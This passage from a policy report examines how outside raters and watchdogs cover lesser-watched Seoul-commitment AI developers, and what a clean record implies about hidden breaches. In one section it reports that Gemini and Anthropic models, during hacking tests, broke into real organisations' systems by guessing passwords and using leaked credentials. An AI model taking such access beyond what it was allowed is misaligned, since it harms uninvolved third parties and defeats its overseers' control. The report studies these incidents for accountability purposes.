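The developer publishes these scores with each release and shares them with an outside auditor every three to six months. It also forecasts how much more training would take it over a threshold. As soon as any of the three conditions fails, stricter measures begin. The developer then runs thorough tests for dangerous abilities, and repeats them at least every six months and for any model with four times the effective compute of the last one tested. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as raw operations, so a developer can't avoid the tests by training more efficiently. If the developer can't confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's abilities, it halts frontier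 development until it can.

The fixed date makes the sample far stricter than the Seoul definition. The best models of early 2024 scored about 127 on the ECI. Every 2026 model in the table above scores well above that, as does Phi-4. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite might also exceed the limit on one of the sample's easy-to-run tests, BioLP-Bench. It scored 24%, while the sample lists 20% for GPT-4o as a reference and recommends a limit well below the scores of such models, though the two scores may not come from identical set-ups. Of the models considered here, perhaps only the old Nova Pro and TII's Falcon models would clearly still count as pre-frontier on general ability.

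The sample's numbers are placeholders, and a developer may move a threshold if a committee approves the change and the company publishes it. A company could reasonably want to do so because early 2024 is too strict a line now that people can download many stronger models. A lenient company could choose numbers that its models won't reach for years, but outsiders could see them and compare them with the scores. In November 2026, METR's *Published company policies* still offered the text as an illustration, not a recommendation.

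### Inflection, which stopped competing

Inflection AI was a leading developer when it made the White House commitments in July 2023. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of its staff, and the company turned from its consumer chatbot to services for businesses. Inflection signed the Seoul commitments two months later.

As with 01.AI, the promise to halt requires almost nothing of such a company, and Inflection has very likely kept it. But the duty to publish a framework had a deadline that applied whatever models a company was building, and Inflection was still among the six signatories without a framework in METR's count of December 2025. It had told FedScoop after the 2024 election that its White House commitments stood, so it hadn't simply forgotten about such promises.

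Inflection's failure to publish probably makes nobody less safe, and it seems less serious than Zhipu's. But a short statement of its position would have let outsiders check its reason for not publishing. Without one, readers of METR's index can't tell a company that has stopped competing to build stronger models from one that is still building them and has chosen not to set a limit.

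## Which developers the ratings and watchdogs cover

Claims that a company broke a safety promise usually come from someone comparing its documents with its conduct. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI regularly receive this scrutiny. The other signatories receive much less, though the amount varies by company.

### Coverage company by company

The table below shows which of six outside checks cover each of eleven Seoul signatories. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on their safety practices. AI Lab Watch (Stein-Perlman, 2025) scored developers on what they do about safety. The Midas Project's Seoul Commitment Tracker graded how well signatories had kept their Seoul commitment. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford, measures how much developers disclose. The last two checks are METR's reviews and published tests by the US and UK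 government institutes, CAISI and AISI.

| Company | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch | Seoul tracker | Transparency Index | METR | CAISI or AISI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Absent | Absent | Covered | Covered | Covered | None known | 3 |
| Mistral | Covered | Absent | Covered | Covered | Absent | None known | 3 |
| Zhipu | Covered | Absent | Covered | Absent | Absent | Covered | 3 |
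| Microsoft | Absent | Covered | Covered | Absent | Partly | None known | 2, and 1 partly |
| Cohere | Absent | Absent | Covered | Absent | Partly | None known | 1, and 1 partly |
| Naver | Absent | Absent | Covered | Absent | Partly | None known | 1, and 1 partly |
| G42 | Absent | Absent | Covered | Absent | Partly | None known | 1, and 1 partly |
| Samsung | Absent | Absent | Covered | Absent | Absent | None known | 1 |
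| TII | Absent | Absent | Covered | Absent | Absent | None known | 1 |
| MiniMax | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | None known | 0 |
| 01.AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | None known | 0 |

In the METR column, "partly" means METR compared the company's framework with others, and "covered" means it also reviewed evidence about a model, as it did for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. METR's index records which signatories have no framework, but that involves no review.

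The five most-watched companies appear in all of the first four checks. The eleven companies in the table appear 14 times out of a possible 44, and nine of those appearances are in a single tracker published in February 2025. Counting the SaferAI and Wang studies would raise the totals only for Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Naver and G42.

### How the raters choose companies

| Check | Which companies | What it measures | Latest known activity |
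|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Nine, chosen by capability, investment and region | 37 indicators in six areas, graded by seven experts | July 2026; appears twice a year |
| AI Lab Watch | Seven developers | Safety work, including planning and sharing information on risks | Last updated in September 2025 |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker | The sixteen original signatories | Whether each kept the Seoul promise | February 2025 report |
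| Transparency Index | Thirteen of the 23 developers contacted | 100 indicators of disclosure | December 2025; appears yearly |
| METR | Seoul signatories, and companies that share evidence with it | Contents of frameworks, and dangerous abilities of some models | Active in late 2026 |
| CAISI and AISI | Developers that give access, and leading open-weight models | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Active in 2026 |

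The Future of Life Institute mainly covers companies that have deployed the most capable models, or that once did and still invest in new ones. For the July 2026 edition, it consulted the 11 April rankings on Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. It also includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The institute has some discretion in applying these criteria, and it kept DeepSeek for one more edition although the company had no model in the top ten at the time.

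The institute's selection rule may explain why Microsoft and Amazon are missing, though it doesn't name the companies it excludes. In April 2026, Microsoft had not yet released MAI-Thinking-1, and Amazon's Ergo was more than seven months away. The OpenAI models that Microsoft sells count for OpenAI. The regional rule doesn't help Cohere, which is Canadian, because the index already includes several North American companies. It probably does help Mistral, as Europe's leading developer. Zhipu can therefore have a grade while Microsoft has none, even though far more businesses buy AI from Microsoft.

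The Transparency Index depends more on developers' cooperation. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 23 developers to report on their own practices. Only seven agreed, or 30%, down from 74% the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers compiled reports on six more, including Mistral, and left the other ten without a score. Microsoft and Cohere may have been among those ten, in which case they avoided a score by not taking part. In 2023, Cohere scored close to that year's average of 37 out of 100.

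The government institutes rely on voluntary agreements with developers to test closed models. They can test open-weight models without permission, which is how both the American and British institutes came to publish results for a Chinese company. Microsoft or Amazon may have let an institute test a model without anyone publishing the results. Such a test might change little. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that a company has no obligation to listen to the testers, who may be unable to verify that a model is safe to release.

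### Results for Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral

Microsoft did poorly in the two categories of AI Lab Watch that are easiest to compare. In a copy from July 2025, Stein-Perlman gave Microsoft 0% for sharing information on risks, against 35% for Anthropic. Microsoft got 1% on planning for dangerous capabilities, slightly better than OpenAI's 0%. The scorecard was last updated five months before Microsoft revised its framework, so these figures are a poor guide to its current practices.

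The Seoul Commitment Tracker covered more of these companies, but in less depth. Ten of the sixteen signatories failed to fulfil every part of the promise, six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project's announcement doesn't name the six, but six is also the number of original signatories that had no framework or draft by the end of that month. It lists Microsoft among the companies whose risk thresholds were vague and incomplete.

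Amazon and Mistral have newer results from the Transparency Index. Amazon wrote its own report, on Nova Premier, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Amazon was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36 out of 100, and it scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

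Mistral's score fell by 37 points in a year. It finished in the bottom group with xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. The group averaged 15, so Mistral scored between 16 and 18. Some of the fall may be due to changes in method, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and Mistral didn't write its own report this time. But Anthropic didn't write one either, and it lost only five points.

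A high score on the index doesn't mean that a company kept its safety promises. Much of the index concerns training data, computing power and how people use a model. IBM received the highest score ever, 95, though it had published only a summary of existing practices instead of the safety framework that the Seoul text called for.

### Zhipu's grade in the AI Safety Index

Zhipu is the only Chinese signatory in the AI Safety Index. Its results in the last two editions are below, with Mistral's for comparison. The December column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

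| Area | Zhipu, December 2025 | Zhipu, July 2026 | Mistral, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F |
| Current harms | D | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | F |
| Information sharing | C- | D | D- |
| Overall | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F (0.33) |

The scores run from 0 to 4.3. The letter grades seem to be rounded down, since Zhipu's six grades in July average only 0.57 when converted to numbers, so an F can still include some credit.

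Zhipu's best mark is for current harms, which depends heavily on its models' performance on public safety benchmarks. In risk assessment, the reviewers found little or nothing of substance to assess. Zhipu received a D- for safety frameworks even though it hasn't published one, because reviewers gave it a little credit for having a dedicated safety team and for signing safety commitments. Credit for signing is generous if it includes the Seoul commitments, in which Zhipu promised to publish a safety framework.

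The Future of Life Institute thinks Zhipu's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation, not the company's own leadership on safety. It gives reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each area so that they don't judge Chinese companies only by the Western habit of publishing voluntary policies. *AI安全指数*, a Chinese repost of the institute's index, reports that an earlier edition gave Zhipu a failing grade, and adds a caveat about the norms behind the scoring.

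Changes to the index probably don't fully explain the fall in Zhipu's score since December. One new reviewer joined the panel, and the institute added indicators on major incidents and military use, but both indicators belong to current harms, the only area where Zhipu improved. Zhipu kept fifth place, a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* swapped Zhipu with DeepSeek and listed Zhipu eighth.

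An ungraded company might have done better or worse than one with a D-, even though the D- looks bad by comparison. According to the index, none of the nine companies ran a human uplift trial on its flagship model. The Nemesys study of Nova 2 Lite seems to have been such a trial, although Lite isn't Amazon's strongest model. Amazon could have stood out on that indicator if the institute had included it.

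The Future of Life Institute doesn't inspect companies, even those it grades in full. It works mainly from public documents and a survey, and has to assume that official reports are true. It can't assess how well companies protect their model weights, and it admits that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice.

### Watchdogs, former staff and leaks

Some breach claims can be made from just two public documents. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model whose rate was 71.9%. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The article describes cases from Watchtower, a dashboard where the Midas Project tracks changes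 to safety policies and violations of them.

In February 2026, the group accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without some of the safeguards that the model's High cybersecurity rating required. The group claimed that the release also violated California's SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

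The Midas Project could make these claims because xAI had published a number and OpenAI had published a rating. Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and Mistral have published much less that it could compare with their conduct. A watchdog with limited time will probably focus on cases it can prove, so companies that promise less may also get less scrutiny.

Gallagher links to five full Watchtower analyses, two on Anthropic and one each on OpenAI, Google and xAI. None is about the eleven companies in the table, although the dashboard may have entries on them that the article leaves out.

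Watchdogs sometimes get new information just by asking. In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning benchmark. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk tests, Google first replied that the earlier model's tests applied, then added that it had run further ones. No one appears to have publicly asked Microsoft why MAI-Thinking-1 has no rating.

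Former employees can reveal things that published documents don't. *One week in AI safety* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's safeguards research team resigned with a public warning and that half of xAI's twelve co-founders had left. Neither is evidence of a breach, but such departures give journalists people to call. The best-documented insider account about the eleven companies concerns Microsoft's early GPT-4 trials in India and came from a former OpenAI researcher.

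Of the nine companies in the July index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat the lack of information on Zhipu and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of whistleblowers or retaliation at either company.

Leaks, regulators and incident databases add little on these companies:

- Transformer mentions a leak in 2026 involving Anthropic's Mythos. No comparable leak from the eleven companies has come to light.
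- Regulators can demand documents that journalists never see, but they often keep them confidential. The clearest public case among the eleven is the Chinese notice about Zhipu's chatbot, which concerned privacy.
- Incident databases collect reported harms, mostly from the news. A company with a popular chatbot will tend to have more entries than one that sells software to banks, even if it is equally careful.

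### Whether scrutiny should go to the most capable models

The raters have good reason to concentrate on the strongest models, because new dangers tend to appear there first and careful assessment takes a lot of work. The AI Safety Index scores nine companies on 37 indicators each, which requires 333 entries. Adding the other nine companies in the table would double that number. Wan and colleagues needed a year to score thirteen companies, and AI Lab Watch was one person's project.

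But how much harm a company could do or prevent also depends on who it lets use a model and how it responds to misuse. Microsoft and Amazon can decide both for the models they sell through their cloud services, including other developers' models. A rating of OpenAI covers OpenAI's tests, but not how Microsoft screens its customers. The seller may add less risk from a model's abilities if the original developer has already tested them, but those tests don't cover the seller's access controls or monitoring.

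Ratings can lag behind open-weight releases. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July index on 3 June 2026 and assessed Zhipu's GLM-5. Zhipu released GLM-5.2, a stronger model, on 16 June, so anyone could already download it when the index came out. If a rater had then found a problem, Zhipu could not have recalled the copies.

The raters don't follow the capability rule strictly. The AI Safety Index includes Mistral, whose Medium 3.5 trailed the frontier by about 16 months on Epoch AI's general index. The Future of Life Institute made an exception for a European company, so it could also make one for large cloud providers or for any company that releases the strongest open-weight model of its time.

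Less capable developers don't need a full assessment either. The Seoul Commitment Tracker covered nine of the eleven companies because it assessed each on a single promise. A yearly update could check whether a company has a framework, whether the framework sets thresholds, and whether the company has published a result from testing its latest model against those thresholds. Most of these checks require only public documents.

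There is some evidence that ratings change what companies disclose. In the 2024 Transparency Index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and every company also scored in 2023 published some. That edition asked companies to write their own reports, which contributed to the new disclosures. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest developers try to avoid very low rankings but see little reason to aim for the top. Microsoft and Cohere had no score in the 2025 edition, so they had no low ranking to avoid.

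## What can be inferred when no breach is reported

A company with no reported breaches may have kept its promises, or it may have broken one without anyone finding out. How much a clean record should reassure a reader depends on how likely the company was to break a promise and how likely the public was to hear about a breach.

### The chance of a hidden breach

Let p be the chance, judged before looking for reports, that a company broke a particular promise. Let d be the chance that such a breach, if it happened, would be public by now.

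Suppose 100 companies make the same promise and 50 break it, so p is 0.5. If d is 0.8, 40 of the breaches become public and 10 stay hidden. The 10 companies with hidden breaches have clean records, as do the 50 that kept the promise. So 10 of the 60 clean records, or about 17%, belong to companies that broke the promise.

If d is only 0.1, the public learns of 5 of the 50 breaches. That leaves 95 companies with clean records, and 45 of them, or about 47%, broke the promise. A clean record therefore lowers a reader's estimate that a company broke the promise only slightly, from 50% to about 47%.

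The general formula is:

Chance of a breach, given no report = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

The top of the fraction is the share of companies that broke the promise and escaped notice. The bottom is the share with no reported breach, which means everyone except the companies that broke the promise and had it exposed. Here are the results for some other values:

| | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.99 |
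|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 18% | 11% | 5% | Under 1% |
| p = 0.5 | 47% | 33% | 17% | 1% |
| p = 0.8 | 78% | 67% | 44% | 4% |

All these inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured p or d for AI companies. The formula assumes that nobody falsely accuses a company of breaking its promise.

The same reasoning applies to a group. Suppose that each of the eleven less-watched companies had a 50% chance of having broken a promise about internal testing, independently of the others. The chance of no reports about any of them would be 57% (0.95^11) if d were 0.1, and about 0.4% (0.6^11) if d were 0.8. A lack of reports about the whole group would therefore be strong evidence of good conduct only if people had been looking for breaches.

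### Deadlines and vague promises

The value of d depends on the promise as well as the company. When a company misses a deadline to publish a safety framework, anyone can see that the document is missing, so d is close to 1. For a promise to test a model during training, d is much lower, because only the company's staff and perhaps a contractor would know if nobody ran the tests.

The clearest breaches on record are missing frameworks, probably because outsiders have a much better chance of catching a missing document than a broken promise about testing. This doesn't mean that companies keep their promises about testing more faithfully than their promises about publishing.

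Vague promises cause a different problem. If a company promises to address "severe" risks and never defines the word, hardly anything it does can count as a breach. Stelling and colleagues note that even under California's SB 53, it is legally unclear what would violate a company's own framework. Such vagueness makes p very low, so the formula gives a reassuring answer whatever the value of d, even though the vagueness makes the company's models no safer.

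The formula estimates only whether a company broke its commitments, so judging whether the company's models are dangerous requires other evidence.

### How long the Gemini intrusions stayed private

Before a breach can become public, somebody has to notice it and somebody who knows about it has to disclose it. If a breach has a 50% chance of being noticed, and a noticed breach has a 20% chance of being disclosed, then d, the chance that a breach becomes public, is 10%. An incident involving Google's Gemini shows how long disclosure can take even after people know.

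In May 2026, a Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a hacking test run by Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company, which happened to share its name with a real one. Irregular had left internet access on by mistake. The model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real.

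Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. On 7 August, it declined to go into details when a journalist asked whether the problem had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Martin (2026), *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. That was about four months after they happened and some seven weeks after Irregular's notice.

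Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that the incidents at the four developers came from a single fault at one supplier. This makes them weaker evidence about the models than four separate escapes would have been. They are still good evidence about disclosure, because the four companies learned of the same problem at about the same time and the public heard about it in stages.

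The intrusions probably weren't a breach as defined here, since neither the White House nor the Seoul text included a promise that tests would never reach an outside system. But anyone who judged Google by its clean record in August would have relied on a record that was about to change. Google is among the most closely watched developers, so a similar incident at a less-watched company could easily stay private for longer.

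Anthropic's part in the episode shows that breaches can also be hard to notice. It found its three incidents by searching more than 141,000 test runs, and it began that review only after OpenAI disclosed a separate attack. Two of the three affected organisations said they had not detected the activity, according to WSVN's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. If Anthropic had never searched, it would have had nothing to disclose and its record would have looked cleaner.

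The delay also means that d starts low and rises with time. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026, so the absence of complaints in its first few days is very weak evidence that no breach occurred.

### Microsoft's trials in India

The closest case among the less-watched companies is Microsoft's trials of an early GPT-4 in Bing in India, without prior approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The trials predate Microsoft's White House commitments and took much longer to become public than the Gemini intrusions.

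Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that Microsoft tested the chatbot openly in November 2022 and that users had already complained about its behaviour, but few people noticed until the following February. Microsoft then told Semafor that its tests of a chat feature in India had begun in late 2020 and used "earlier models". Outsiders could therefore see a chatbot misbehaving, but they couldn't tell which model it used or whether the board had approved the trial.

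The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo did not make his allegation about GPT-4 until June 2024, about 19 months after the test. In the NZ Herald's version of the story, he also said that the board learned of the trials through reports that Bing was acting strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft's initial denial seems to have weakened the story's effect. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted the denial and predicted that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed.

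Some of the people responsible for oversight were also poorly informed. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that the OpenAI board member Tasha McCauley heard about the deployment informally after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it during the meeting. An outside rater reading published documents had very little chance of discovering a deployment that a director of the partner company could miss.

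### Evidence from fraud and pollution audits

Researchers have studied detection for much longer in other industries. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that detection depended largely on employees, journalists and industry regulators, not on the more obvious candidates (investors, auditors and the US financial regulator). People were more likely to come forward if they had access to information or could earn a financial reward.

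The AI cases fit this pattern, since the public learned about the India case from a former OpenAI employee and the Gemini case from a newspaper. But the study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many stayed hidden. Broken voluntary AI promises may also be harder to detect than fraud, because fraud is illegal and often leaves victims who want their money back, while a skipped safety test may leave no victim.

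A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives more direct evidence about companies that pay for their own checks. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants and randomly chose half for a different system:

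- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, so the plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent technicians made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Plants often paid less than an honest audit would have cost, so some auditors probably didn't take all the measurements. The new system made false reports of compliance 80% less likely. The same auditors were more truthful at plants in the new system than at their other clients, so the improvement didn't come from hiring people who were more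 honest.

The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive better information. This suggests p and d are connected. A company that expects outsiders to find a breach has more reason to avoid one, so weak scrutiny can make breaches more common and harder to find.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one mattered, and they caution that the results may not apply to other sectors. AI evaluators may also care more about their reputations than cheap pollution auditors do. But the conflict of interest is similar, because Amazon hired the firm that assessed its models for CBRN risks, and the companies that signed the September 2026 accord will hire their own auditors.

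AI developers may also try to limit what evaluators publish. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. If an evaluator accepts such terms, its work still makes it more likely that somebody notices a problem, but the public may not hear about it.

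### Observations that separate the explanations

Compliance, thin promises and a lack of scrutiny would all produce a clean record, and more than one of them can apply to the same company. A reader therefore needs observations that are more likely under one explanation than under the others. The table applies six to Amazon and Samsung:

| Observation | Explanation it favours | Amazon | Samsung |
|---|---|---|---|
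| Dated test results | Compliance | Dated reports on two models, though the tests themselves are mostly undated | None published |
| Outside verification | Compliance | For CBRN weapons and AI research, but not cyberattacks | None known for its language models |
| Undefined thresholds | Thin promises | No; it defines three, all high | Yes; it sets none |
| Narrow scope | Thin promises | Partly; it doesn't define "frontier model" | Yes; the framework is for on-device AI |
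| Absence from ratings | Lack of scrutiny | Covered by three of six outside checks | Covered by one of six |
| No access for testers | Lack of scrutiny | No; outsiders tested models or reviewed transcripts | No access known |

Dated test results are evidence of compliance because a company that skipped its tests would have to make the results up, and outsiders can often rerun the public benchmarks. They are most useful when the dates show that the tests came before the release. Undefined thresholds suggest that a company promised little, because no test result could show that it had broken its promise. Absence from ratings is weaker evidence, since a rater may leave out a company simply because its models aren't very capable.

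The best explanation for why no one has reported Amazon breaking its promise to test models for dangerous abilities is that it kept the promise, at least for Nova Premier and Nova 2 Lite. Its high thresholds also help explain the clean record, because Amazon could find some worrying abilities in a model without having to hold it back. The record is less informative about Nova 2 Pro, for which Amazon published only a summary.

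The lack of reported breaches at Samsung is due more to how little the company promised than to a lack of scrutiny. An outsider with full access could measure how dangerous a Samsung model was, but would have no company threshold to compare the result with. Samsung did promise in Seoul to set such thresholds, and anyone can see that its framework has none. The only open question about that promise is whether the Seoul commitments covered Samsung's models at all.

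The formula would be misleading as a way to rank Amazon and Samsung on whether they had released a model above their own thresholds. If p is 0.1 and d is 0.3 for Amazon, the chance of a hidden breach is about 7%. Samsung has no threshold to exceed, so its p might be 0.01, and even with d at 0.1 the chance is about 0.9%. Samsung would look roughly eight times more trustworthy because it had promised less, although Amazon has given the public far more evidence about its models.
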